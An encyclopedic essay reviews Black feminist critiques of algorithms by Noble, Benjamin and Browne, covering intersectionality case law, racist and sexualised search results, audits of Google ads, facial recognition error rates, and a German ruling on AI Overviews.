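# Black feminist critiques of algorithms: Noble, Benjamin and Browne

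## Black feminist thought and the three books

Black feminist critiques of algorithms examine how search engines, surveillance tools and automated decisions treat people differently by race and gender. The three central books are Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015), Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019). All three argue that a system can discriminate even if nobody who built it is racist, and even if it never takes race as an input.

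In *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to her 2019 book, Benjamin asks readers to judge a technology by its outcomes, whatever its makers believe. Her example is a rule that involves no computer. The first Trump administration proposed requiring people to work in return for Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor. Some Republican-controlled states added a waiver for areas with high unemployment. The waiver does not mention race, but poor white people in rural areas would qualify, while most Black city residents would not, because the wealthier suburbs around them lower the area's unemployment rate. Benjamin plainly suspects the lawmakers of knowing this, though the waiver would have the same effect if they did not. The local unemployment rate is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters and can reflect racial differences.

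The claim leaves room for prejudiced designers, though the three authors differ in how much weight they give them. Noble points to the 2017 memo in which Google engineer James Damore attributed the shortage of women in software partly to psychology, and argues that such attitudes cannot be kept out of the product. When she interprets search results, however, she leaves out the intentions of Google and its advertisers. Benjamin grants that open white supremacists thrive online but worries that they take attention that subtler cases need. Browne's older material concerns slaveholders and officials who named race openly, so the claim fits her chapters on biometrics and airports better than the rest of her book.

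All of this draws on Black feminist thought, a tradition that analyses power from the experience of Black women and treats race, gender and class together. Two of its ideas are central to what follows.

### Intersectionality and the General Motors case

Intersectionality is the idea that overlapping forms of discrimination can produce harms that looking at race or gender alone would miss. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term, based her argument in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) on employment lawsuits, mainly one that five Black women brought against General Motors and their union over layoffs at a St. Louis car plant.

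*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, decided by the Eighth Circuit in 1977, records how the company hired and laid off Black women at its St. Louis plant. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It kept women off nearly all assembly work, citing state laws that limited their working day to nine hours. The main exception was the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but no Black woman worked there. After General Motors dropped these limits in May 1970, it hired 6 Black women that year, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, after a recession began, the company cut about a quarter of the plant's workforce, from 8,561 workers to 6,378, under a "last hired, first fired" rule in the union contract. Of the plant's roughly 155 Black women, only the janitor kept her job.

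The seniority rule depended only on the date of hire. Since the plant had hired almost no Black women before 1970, the rule carried that exclusion into 1974 without any manager having to look at anyone's race or sex. Noble, Benjamin and Browne later describe a similar process in software.

The trial judge wrote that the suit had to stand as a claim of "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". On sex, the court reasoned that General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the seniority system had no past sex discrimination to perpetuate, but those women were white. On race, the court recommended merging the claim with another suit against the company. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race case. The judge answered that nothing in the Act's legislative history showed an aim of creating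 a new class of Black women with greater standing than, for example, a Black man. Crenshaw concluded that white women's experience had set the limits of sex discrimination and Black men's experience the limits of race discrimination, so Black women were protected only where their own experience matched one or the other.

On appeal, the Eighth Circuit judges wrote that they did not "subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. They upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw also acknowledges that other courts had found Black women protected by Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. So the 1976 decision is better evidence of a way of reasoning than of settled American law.

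A second lawsuit, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), had the opposite problem. Moore, a Black woman, alleged that her employer had passed her over for promotion. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held more than 70 per cent of the first-level supervisory posts and Black women at most 2.2 per cent. The court would not let Moore represent all women because she had complained specifically as a Black woman, and it then limited her statistics to qualified Black women. She was suing under the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a practice unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. Such a claim needs a statistically significant gap, and the court had left a group so small that promoting two people would have closed the gap.

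Crenshaw anticipates the charge that her argument is inconsistent because Black women seem to suffer both from being grouped with others and from being set apart. She replies by comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person standing in the middle may be hit by a car from one street or by cars from several at once. Black women sometimes meet the discrimination that white women meet, sometimes the kind that Black men meet, often both together, and sometimes a kind directed at Black women in particular. If courts require proof of which kind caused the harm before they grant relief, like calling an ambulance only after the driver at fault has been identified, they will miss many of the injuries.

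The term "intersectionality" has since spread well beyond employment law. In *The Difference That Power Makes*, Hill Collins (2017) concedes that it has no standard definition, though most people who use it would accept that racism, sexism and class exploitation shape one another.

### Controlling images

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins supplied the other idea, controlling images, in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). These are stock stereotypes that make unequal treatment look natural. Kunushevci's interview with Collins, *The Representation of African-American Women* (2017), lists four: the mule, who works like an animal without complaint; the jezebel, a highly sexual woman whom storytellers often cast as a prostitute; the mammy, a perfectly loyal domestic servant; and the "Black lady", who has given up family for a career.

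Collins calls these images social scripts, because other people learn from them how to treat Black women, and Black women learn what to expect of themselves. The mammy image presents Black women as happiest looking after a white family, so their confinement to domestic service looks like a matter of temperament, and nobody needs to ask which other employers would hire them. Under slavery, the jezebel image excused the rape of enslaved women by portraying them as insatiable. Collins holds that such images outlive the conditions that produced them. Noble relies on this point when she treats Google's pornographic results for "black girls" as an old stereotype in a new medium.

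This theory is a persuasive but limited interpretation of culture. It identifies a recurring image and the interests that image served. It does not establish how strongly a given image changes the behaviour of the people who see it, which would require experiments and surveys.

### Redlining

The books also draw on the history of redlining, the denial of loans, insurance or services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there. In the 1930s, US federal housing officials graded city districts by lending risk and nearly always gave Black neighbourhoods the lowest grade, which was coloured red on their maps. Families there struggled to get an ordinary mortgage whatever their income, and so had less property to pass on. Congress outlawed redlining in housing in 1968, but segregation persisted, so a postal code still reveals a good deal about race. Noble uses the term "technological redlining"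 for digital decisions that reinforce the same kind of divisions.

### The authors and their evidence

Browne, who teaches African and African diaspora studies at the University of Texas at Austin, works between sociology and Black studies. *Dark Matters*, published in October 2015, traces modern surveillance to the methods slaveholders and colonial governments used to watch Black people: branding, notices for runaways, and lantern laws that made enslaved people carry a light after dark. Drawing on archives and art, Browne examines the plan of the slave ship *Brooks*, the British register of Black evacuees known as the *Book of Negroes*, and Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison design that lets one guard observe every inmate. The book also examines contemporary art and airport security. This material can establish a lineage of practices and ideas, but not how often a present-day scanner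 fails. Jeramy DeCristo, in an otherwise favourable review, found the analysis digressive at times.

Before she studied algorithms, Noble spent twelve years in multicultural marketing and advertising, selling brands to African American and Latino customers. Much of her work was risk management, protecting client companies from lost sales when customers of colour found a brand insulting. She then did graduate training in library and information science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where she wrote her 2012 dissertation, *Searching for black girls: old traditions in new media*.

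Noble's careers in marketing and librarianship both shaped *Algorithms of Oppression*. As a former marketer, she knows that advertisers pay for keywords to reach the people who search for them, and she treats Google as an advertising business first and a source of information second. Her training as a librarian led her to focus on classification. Library catalogues sorted people under demeaning headings long before search engines existed, and she sees search engines as continuing that practice. The book examines what Google returned about Black women and girls, and whose interests those results served. Its main evidence is a set of dated screenshots, which Noble reads closely.

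In the preface to *Race after Technology*, Benjamin, a sociologist of science and technology at Princeton, recalls growing up in a heavily policed part of Los Angeles, where helicopters flew low enough to shake the roof, and describes data collection as surveillance without the noise. She asks why technical fixes for bias so often reproduce it, a pattern she calls the New Jim Code. She describes her approach as combining science and technology studies, which examines the social decisions hidden inside technical objects, with critical race studies.

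Benjamin's evidence consists of case studies, many from other people's research and reporting. One is an audit of California's gang database, in which Black and Latino people made up 87 per cent of the entries. The auditors also found entries for babies under a year old, some of them listed as having described themselves as gang members. The cases cover a wide range of subjects, but the strength of her argument varies with the strength of the study or news report she relies on.

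### Close reading and auditing

Much of the later dispute over these books concerns method, especially Noble's. Close reading means working out in detail what a small number of texts or images communicate. Noble uses a version called critical discourse analysis, which she takes from the linguist Norman Fairclough. The analyst describes the words and layout on a page, interprets how people produce and receive them, and then explains them by the surrounding social conditions. Applied to a page of search results, this method can show that a particular failure happened, what the page conveys to a reader about a group, and which older stereotypes it repeats.

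A screenshot of a search result does not show how often the result appeared, whether other groups fared better, or which part of the system was responsible. Noble acknowledges the first limit. She says her work captures one moment, and she expected any book about Google to be out of date by the time it was published.

An algorithm audit measures how often a system produces a given result and how its results differ between groups. The auditor chooses the inputs and compares the outputs, usually without access to the code. The design predates the algorithms it is now used to test. In an experiment that Benjamin retells, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and varied the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap equal to the effect of about eight more years of work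 experience. Because the researchers assigned the names themselves, differences between real applicants cannot explain the result.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney applied the same logic to the web after a Google search for her own name suggested that she had an arrest record. She searched for many names and found that Black names were associated with arrest records much more often than white ones. Benjamin reports the explanation that Google's software had learned from the clicks of prejudiced users and applied their preferences to everyone's results. This may well be right, but Sweeney's searches could not determine the cause from outside the system. An advertiser who wrote different text for different names could have produced the same pattern. An audit without access to the system can therefore be little better than a close reading for establishing cause.

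Auditors also have to choose their groups in advance. If they compare Black people with white people, and then women with men, they repeat the St. Louis court's procedure and can miss a harm that falls on Black women alone. Finer groups help, but they shrink quickly, as Moore discovered in court. In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, Turcios, Smith and Boyd (2025) describe the same problem in machine learning. Researchers in one project they examined tested models on US Census data and had fewer and fewer examples as they added categories. Across three such projects, they found that researchers often departed from the tradition's core concerns, and they warn that intersectionality can become a way of handling combined identities that neglects power and social justice. Three cases are too few to describe a whole field, but the criticism does identify a real gap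 between the methods. An audit can count how often pornography appears in results for a query about girls, but deciding that this is the wrong answer, and for whom, takes the sort of judgement that Noble tries to supply in her readings.

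## Noble on search engines, and what later audits found

### The "black girls" search

Noble's main example is a Google search for "black girls", which for several years returned mostly pornography. *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) recounts that she first tried it in 2009, when André Brock, a friend at the University of Michigan, told her to see what came up. She assumed the result was a temporary fault. In spring 2011 she repeated the search while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and again got a page of pornography. The book's introduction dates what is apparently the same search to autumn 2010. Her argument does not depend on either date, because she kept a screenshot of the first page of results from 18 September 2011.

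Noble had not typed "porn" or "sex". Her browsing history had not helped, though she had done a lot of Black feminist reading on the same laptop. For years she told her students to try the search themselves. They found that "White girls" gave much tamer results, according to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies.

Noble wrote about Google's results for "black girls" in *Bitch* magazine in 2012. By August of that year pornography no longer led those results, though results for women and girls from other groups, such as Latinas and Asians, had not improved. Google made no official statement, and it had also updated its ranking system by then. Noble accepts that outsiders cannot tell whether her article prompted the change.

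Noble calls such output algorithmic oppression, meaning racist and sexist results that come from the way the web ordinarily works rather than from occasional faults. One bad page appearing or disappearing cannot settle whether she is right. If she is, similar results should keep turning up for other queries and in other products, while companies deal with them one at a time. The book collects more cases, including Google's suggestions for completing "why are black women so", which included "angry", "loud" and "lazy". Noble reads these too as controlling images.

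### Why pornography came first

Noble begins her explanation with the companies that want search traffic. The search engine optimisation industry sells ways to move a website up the results by rewriting its text and code and getting other sites to link to it. Pornography companies had the money and motive to do this for phrases like "black girls". Noble argues that they in effect took over the phrase, and that the girls it describes had no comparable means of taking it back.

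Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, modelled its ranking method, PageRank, on the counting of academic citations. A link to a page counts as a vote for it, and the page's score corresponds to the chance that someone clicking links at random would land there. Noble, who trained as a librarian, objects to the comparison because reviewers check a scholar's work before its citations count for anything, while anyone can put up a link for any reason. In 2005 people exploited this to make George W. Bush come up in searches for "miserable failure". The results that people click or pass over also affect what later users see. Noble points out that a minority has little control over how it appears in a system that follows the majority.

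Advertisers choose keywords and pay Google when someone clicks on their advertisement. In an appendix to the paper that described their search engine, Brin and Page warned that a search engine funded this way would favour advertisers over users. Noble infers that Google had little reason to change a profitable arrangement. She also claims that advertising influences the unpaid results, but her evidence for this is thin. She relies on a 2010 Consumer Watchdog report that accused Google of placing its own maps and videos above its competitors'. She adds that paying advertisers moved up as well, but gives no measurements. Even if Google did favour its own services, it may not have given pornographers who bought advertisements a better unpaid ranking.

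Users then trust what they find at the top. In a 2012 Pew survey, 73 per cent of search engine users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy. Pew also found that only 38 per cent knew the difference between paid and unpaid results. A pornographic site that tops the list for "black girls" therefore gains an authority it would not have had on its own.

Finally, Noble argues that Google corrects such results only under pressure. For years a search for "Jew" brought up antisemitic sites. Google answered complaints with a note explaining that computers had produced the ranking, and advised people to search for "Jewish people" instead. In 2012 the results still mixed antisemitic pages with informative ones. Yet researchers at Harvard had found ten years earlier that Google was filtering out neo-Nazi sites where local law required it, so the company could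 remove results and chose when to do so. Noble is also troubled that Google removed those pages without telling the people searching, so she is not simply calling for more filtering.

### Dylann Roof and the "data void"

In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. In his manifesto he traced his beliefs to a Google search for "black on White crime", made after reading about the killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager. He wrote that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist organisation. In an essay on the case, Noble (2017) argued that Google had shown him propaganda when he needed crime statistics. FBI figures show that other white Americans commit most of the violence against white Americans.

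Nobody can check what Roof saw, because no public archive keeps old search rankings. NPR reporters searched for the phrase in December 2016 and January 2017 for their story *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google For Information About Race?* (2017), which the San Diego station KPBS also carried. They did not find the Council, but the top five results included two other racist publications, and a neo-Nazi forum appeared on the first page. Google suggested the rest of the phrase once they had typed "black on".

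Golebiewski and Boyd (2018) offer a different explanation in *Data Voids*. Both worked for Microsoft, Golebiewski on its search engine Bing, so they knew the technology well but also had a stake in how people judged it. A data void is a search term for which there are few relevant pages, or only bad ones. Almost nobody outside white supremacist circles built websites around Roof's phrase, so searches for it returned little besides white supremacist sites. After the murders, news coverage added other results, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase. Golebiewski and Boyd conclude that deleting pages does little good unless someone replaces them with better ones.

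This account conflicts with Noble's less than it first appears to. In Colorlines' *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*, Noble herself says that the phrase tends to appear on white supremacist and neo-Nazi sites. She differs over responsibility, arguing that a company that presents ten links as the best available answer is responsible for them even when the available pages are poor. The void also explains the results for "black girls" less well. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that pornographers had produced more material for Google to find than anyone writing for young Black women. Noble replied that there were many Black communities online and that search engines failed to pick them up.

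Roof's case is weaker evidence of how search results affect people. By his own account, he had decided that Martin's killer was in the right before he typed the phrase. His lawyer, who was trying to explain the crime to a jury, had an incentive to blame the internet. In her 2017 essay, Noble claims more carefully that the results strengthened an outlook that was already racist. That is plausible, though it leaves open whether better results would have changed anything.

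### Regulation, break-up and public search

Noble wants governments to regulate search engines, and names the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as the regulator. She also wants governments to break up monopolies such as Google, whose power she thinks makes real competition impossible. Finally, she wants publicly funded search that does not depend on advertising, with libraries helping to counter commercial control of information.

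Regulation faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where courts have repeatedly treated search rankings as speech protected by the First Amendment. Breaking up Google might achieve less than Noble hopes. Golebiewski and Boyd report that Roof's phrase gave very problematic results on the major search engines generally, and a smaller company that sold the same advertisements would have the same incentives. Public search answers her argument most directly because it removes the advertiser. Its managers would still have to rank pages somehow, and if they counted links and clicks, the rankings would still favor the majority.

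### Burns's objections

In February 2018 Alexander Magoun, a historian at the engineering association IEEE, attacked Noble's book from an official Twitter account, then apologised and admitted that he had not read it. The geographer Ryan Burns offered a more useful challenge in *Book Review Symposium* (2019). He shares many of Noble's politics and agrees that search should be a public resource, but he doubts that her method can support her conclusions.

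He complains that readers see screenshots and never an algorithm. Google runs several linked versions of its software at once, so readers cannot tell from a page of results which part produced it. He thinks Noble at first separates ordinary ranking, advertising and search engine optimisation, but later lumps them together as "the algorithm". In *Author's reply*, Noble compares her work to the close reading of a Beyoncé video, which a critic can interpret without knowing how the camera works. This is a good defence of her reading of the page, but not of her claims about why the page looked as it did, which depend on how the search engine works. She partly concedes this, saying that she cut detailed chapters on method when she turned her dissertation into a book.

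Burns also suspects that personal data may explain much of what Noble saw, since Google adjusts results to a user's location and search history. Noble has the stronger argument here, because her search history should have pushed the results the other way, and she cites 2011 research that found different users often saw similar content. Later auditors who tried to avoid personalisation also found sexualised results.

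Burns's last objection is that the web is already full of racism, so a search engine may only be revealing it. Google gave NPR much the same defence when it called search "a reflection of the content and information that is available on the Internet". Noble had met the idea in 2013, when an advertising agency made posters for the United Nations out of Google's suggestions for phrases such as "women should". She complained that the campaign blamed only users, not the search engine. She replies to Burns that Google shows only part of society, "a slice, a racist and sexist slice" that the pornography industry selected because it was profitable, and that search engines help make reality.

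This reply contains two claims. The first is that Google distorts what is on the web, a factual matter that her screenshots cannot settle. The second is that Google should not repeat the web's racism at the top of a trusted page, even if it copies the web faithfully. Burns's objection does not refute the second claim, because that claim depends on what people are entitled to expect from a search engine. To support the idea that search engines make reality, Noble cites experiments by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who changed people's voting preferences by reordering search results about candidates. Most participants did not notice. The experiments support the general idea that ranking influences opinion, but they did not test opinions about Black women.

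### Advertisements and keywords

Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study found advertisements for arrest records far more often beside Black names, which extends the problem from unpaid search results to paid ones. Google responded that it did no racial profiling and that advertisers chose their own keywords. One of the background-check companies said it had no technology for connecting a name with a race. Both statements could be true if Benjamin is right that the software learned from users' clicks. That would fit Noble's view that discrimination can result from ordinary commercial activity.

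In 2020 reporters at The Markup tested Google's Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms for advertisers to bid on. When they entered "Black girls", it offered 435 suggestions. Google's filter flagged 203 of these as adult, and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" also returned mostly pornographic suggestions, while "White girls" returned no suggestions at all.

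This strongly supports Noble's prediction that the problem would recur elsewhere. Eight years after pornography had left the top of the search results, Google was still recommending it to advertisers under the same phrase. The correction also followed the course she describes, as Google appears to have blocked every combination of a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys" shortly after the reporters asked for comment. The empty list for "White girls" is harder to interpret. Pornographers use that phrase too, so an unfiltered tool should have suggested something. Google may already have blocked the terms for white people and neglected the others, but it gave no explanation.

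The test has limits as evidence for her account. The public does not use Keyword Planner, and Google said it would not necessarily have approved advertisements for the terms the tool suggested. "Black boys", "Latino boys" and "Asian boys" also produced mainly pornographic suggestions, so in this tool the harm depended on race and was not limited to girls.

### An audit of 1,694 searches

*Foreign beauties want to meet you* (2022) reports a much larger test of search itself. Urman and Makhortykh combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words ("people", "women", "men", "females", "males", "girls" and "boys") to make 1,694 queries. In July and August 2020 they ran these repeatedly through servers in Washington and Dublin and saved the first page of results each time. They sent the queries from a programming console rather than an ordinary browser to minimise personalisation.

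Of the queries that averaged at least one advertisement a day, about 83 per cent in the American sample and 88 per cent in the Irish one concerned women or girls. More than 90 per cent of the advertisements led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites. Searches for "Ukrainian females" drew the most advertisements, about seven at a time, and even searches for "Ukrainian males" mostly brought up advertisements for Ukrainian women.

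Urman and Makhortykh tested whether advertisers were just buying the most popular searches. They used Google's popularity data to rank each of the ten queries with the most advertisements against sets of four that had none. They report that all but one of the ten were consistently less popular, but their figures are more mixed. In the American sample, "Russian females" came nearly last of five on average, while "Russian women" came second. The results are enough to reject popularity as the explanation, but they do not show that advertisers prefer unpopular searches.

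For the unpaid results, Urman and Makhortykh measured which words tended to appear in similar contexts. Most words about sex, dating and looks were closer to women than to men, although "porn" and "erotic" were closer to men. "Black" had comparatively few strong sexual associations, but the measure is rough, so this result deserves some caution. In the Irish sample the most sexualised term was "Luxembourger", and "Dutch" and "Scandinavian" scored highly in both countries. However, Urman and Makhortykh also confirm directly that the "Black girls" results had improved since Noble described them.

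The audit supports Noble's commercial explanation better than her racial one. Hundreds of searches that did not mention sex returned results offering women for sale, and Google made money from this. But many of the women most affected were Ukrainian or Russian, and so mostly white, which a market in foreign brides can explain and anti-Black racism cannot. The improved results for Black women are compatible with her claim that Google repairs what critics publicise, but they count against any stronger claim that search engines are bound to treat Black women worst.

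Her suggestion that advertising affects unpaid results remains unproven. In the American sample, sites that advertised made up 2.9 per cent of unpaid links for searches with advertisements and 2.3 per cent for searches without them, a small but statistically significant difference. The Irish sample showed no significant difference. Popular dating sites might also buy more advertisements and attract more links without one causing the other. Urman and Makhortykh say they cannot tell whether Google reflects existing stereotypes or distorts them further, because they could see only its outputs. Burns had also left that question open.

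Google told Reuters in March 2022 that over the previous year it had cut explicit results by 30 per cent for searches such as "Latina teenager". If the figure is right, the reduction came about ten years after Noble reported that searches for Latinas still returned such results, although searches for "black girls" no longer did.

### AI Overviews and the Munich ruling

Google now often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. This weakens the defence that search only reflects the web, as a German court has already decided in a case unrelated to race. Google's autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam" alongside a Munich publisher's name. In January 2026, a search for the two together produced an overview stating that the company was known for dishonest practices. The publisher and a related company sued, and on 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München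 I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction they wanted.

German law distinguishes between someone who causes an injury directly and someone who only contributes to it. Courts had treated search engines as contributors, so Google had to act on a link only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated AI Overviews as a direct cause. The overview had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and had connected the publisher with other businesses, which none of the linked pages did. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so the judges treated the statements as Google's own.

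Google argued that users could check the links. The judges replied that a person who makes a statement is not excused because others can disprove it. They added that the leniency earlier courts had shown to search engines did not extend to the summaries, because people need links to find their way around the internet but can manage without summaries. They also reasoned that if Google were not directly liable, the publisher might have no one to sue, because no other website had made the false claim.

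Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the decision in a series of broadly similar recent German rulings, one of which can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich decision is provisional, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

The ruling gives legal force, for AI summaries, to something close to Noble's claim that search engines make reality. It would have done little about the page of links she saw in 2011. It might not help with a demeaning summary of Black women either, since the two publishers could sue because the overview had named them, and a stereotype doesn't identify anyone in particular.

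## Surveillance, default settings and technological redlining

### New York's lantern laws

Unlike Noble, who studied people who were searching, Browne studies people under surveillance, and her cases begin long before computers. In April 1712 enslaved people in New York set fire to a building and attacked the colonists who came running. In a letter reprinted in *Letters of 1712 Slave Revolt* (2021), Governor Robert Hunter reported nine colonists dead and 21 executions. The following March the city's council passed a law barring enslaved Black and Native people over fourteen from being on the streets more than an hour after sunset without a lantern and a lit candle. Anyone convicted faced 39 lashes if their owner wished it.

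Learning for Justice's *A Law For Regulating Negroes and Slaves in the Night Time* reprints a fuller version from 1731. The law let any subject of the king seize an enslaved person who had no light. The prisoner stayed in jail until the owner paid the captor four shillings plus costs. Enslaved people walking with their owner or a white member of the household needed no lantern, and up to three people working together could share one.

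The city thus got surveillance with little effort of its own, because enslaved people had to carry the light that exposed them and the reward gave everyone else a reason to look. The law covered only enslaved people, but a stranger in the dark could not tell who was free, so free Black New Yorkers probably had reason to carry a lantern too.

Browne calls this kind of watching "racializing surveillance" because it fixes racial boundaries as well as sorting people by them. She calls the response "dark sousveillance". The engineer Steve Mann had used "sousveillance" for people without authority recording those who have it, as George Holliday did when he filmed Los Angeles police beating Rodney King in 1991. Browne widens the idea to include escaping notice. Greene's *Digital Dark Matters* describes how people fleeing slavery used aliases, disguises and forged papers to reach British-held New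 York. But in 1783 the same people fought to be listed in the *Book of Negroes*, because only those listed could sail.

Browne also counts contemporary art as resistance, but her reviewers are less convinced by this. Lingel (2016), in *Review of Dark Matters*, doubts that a machine that reads visitors' biometric data without storing it would make many of them think hard about who profits from such data. *Blinded by surveillance*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, criticizes Browne for celebrating style tips for confusing artificial intelligence without asking whether they work.

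### Prototypical whiteness and face recognition

Browne uses the term "prototypical whiteness" to describe how white bodies are treated as the standard for which a technology is built. One of her examples is a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not her Black colleague's. Lentin, in *Black sousveillance against 'prototypical whiteness'*, highlights another of Browne's examples, a paper in which researchers reported that their software was "inclined to classify Africans as males". These two examples are not enough to establish a general pattern.

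In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 per cent, while error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent. All three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women by the following year. The products also performed a different task from police software, which searches for a face among stored photographs.

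The software can miss a true match or produce a false one. According to *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards agency NIST, misses depend heavily on picture quality and can occur, for example, when a camera under-exposes dark skin. False matches occur even with good pictures, and one possible cause is that developers trained the software on too few faces from a particular group. Both explanations fit Browne's idea of a default body.

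Differences between groups remain large in some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from searches of 727,975 border photographs. In one, the rate of false matches was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. In another, it was about 19 times higher for West African women, and in a third it was at most three times the European rate. Group size cannot explain the West African figure. A group with more people in the database has more chances of a false match, but the database held fewer West African women (10,675) than eastern European women (27,994).

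The East Asian result suggests that the problem is wider than anti-Black racism. In 2019 NIST found differences between groups in most algorithms, though some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap between Asian and white faces. The default apparently depends on which people's faces are in the pictures developers have. That supports Browne's view that there is a prototype, but the prototype need not be white everywhere.

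British police run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests gives the software a success rate of over 99 per cent when the right person is in the database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), which ran the tests, also measured how often the software returned a match for someone who was not in the database. At a lower setting, which accepts weaker resemblances, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women. The combined figure of 5.5 per cent is accurate for neither group, which is the problem Crenshaw identified in the General Motors case.

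Lower settings in facial recognition software produce more names, including more wrong ones. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the forces succeeded after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Browne's concept covers the software's design but not this decision, which police made when the bias was already known.

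The Home Office has since chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national service. In 2025 it had said that the replacement algorithm could run without significant differences between groups. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* story, reports that police inspectors found in November 2026 that the search tool still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises new legislation and an independent watchdog.

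In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false matches by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Better software might have prevented the false match, but anyone who compared her with the footage would also have seen that she was not the suspect.

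### Does the line from slavery to biometrics show a cause?

Browne moves from branding irons and lanterns to iris scanners and airports, and the connection between them is not always clear. In *The Surveillance of Blackness*, an interview with Garcia-Rojas, she says the lantern laws show that the legal framework for stop-and-frisk policing "was established long before our contemporary era". She also welcomes a comparison between the lanterns and Omnipresence, a New York police programme that shines bright lights on some housing projects all night. The resemblance is striking, but she does not trace a series of laws or police manuals from one to the other.

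Greene reads Browne as identifying recurring methods for dividing people into groups and recording what each group is worth. He denies that her point is to trace a direct line of technical development. *Blinded by surveillance* attributes to her the stronger claim that the history of surveillance is founded in the history of slavery, and asks why she should start with American slavery and pass over Rome. Roman law also treated slaves as property, and it accepted their information about crimes only if they gave it under torture.

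Browne's evidence supports Greene's version better. For instance, she notes that Jeremy Bentham sketched his Panopticon on a journey during which he sailed with 18 enslaved young women. This connects a model of modern surveillance to slavery, but it does not show that the ship influenced the prison's design. Historians can document a colonial influence on policing in the case of fingerprinting. British officials developed its use in colonial Bengal, and Scotland Yard adopted a system devised by one of them, Edward Henry, in 1901. This practice came from British rule in India, not American slavery, which helps the reviewer's case.

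The analogy is still a useful guide to where to look. A reader of Browne will ask whose faces a scanner's developers had in mind, and the tests found real differences. The immediate causes of those differences, though, lie in the photographs, the training data and the settings operators choose.

### The New Jim Code

Benjamin uses the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequity but are promoted as more objective or progressive than what came before. She adapted the phrase from Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* (2010), which argues that mass imprisonment now does much of what the segregation laws known as Jim Crow once did. The promise of fairness is essential to the definition, so a racist website that makes no such promise would be harmful but not a good example. Hopkins's review of Benjamin's book sets out the New Jim Code's four dimensions, each of which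 has its own chapter in the book.

Engineered inequity refers to designs that amplify a hierarchy. In the 2016 Beauty AI contest, software judged photographs from about 6,000 people around the world. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, and only one had dark skin. The organisers said their data contained too few people from minorities. That may explain the result, but they had still promoted the software as an impartial judge of beauty, which has no neutral standard.

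Default discrimination occurs when designers ignore social divisions and so repeat them. *Discriminatory data*, another review, recounts Benjamin's example of Google Maps directing a driver to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The driver, a Black woman, joked that she now knew no Black engineers worked there. Predictive policing has more serious consequences. If software sends officers to districts with many recorded crimes, they will record more crimes there, and the forecast will look accurate. In a talk on *Race After Technology*, Benjamin praises a parody that maps where financial crime is likely. It also has a face-recognition tool in development, trained on 7,000 photographs of corporate executives. The parody works because police forecasts also depend on which crimes somebody decided to count.

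Coded exposure concerns who is visible and on what terms. Manufacturers calibrated colour film on white subjects, so it distorted darker skin. Yet *Discriminatory data* notes that surveillance cameras are disproportionately used to watch dark-skinned people. Better film corrects only the distortion, and may make the surveillance worse. Similarly, with face recognition, it is insulting when a camera fails to detect someone's face, but that person may be better off if a police search misses it.

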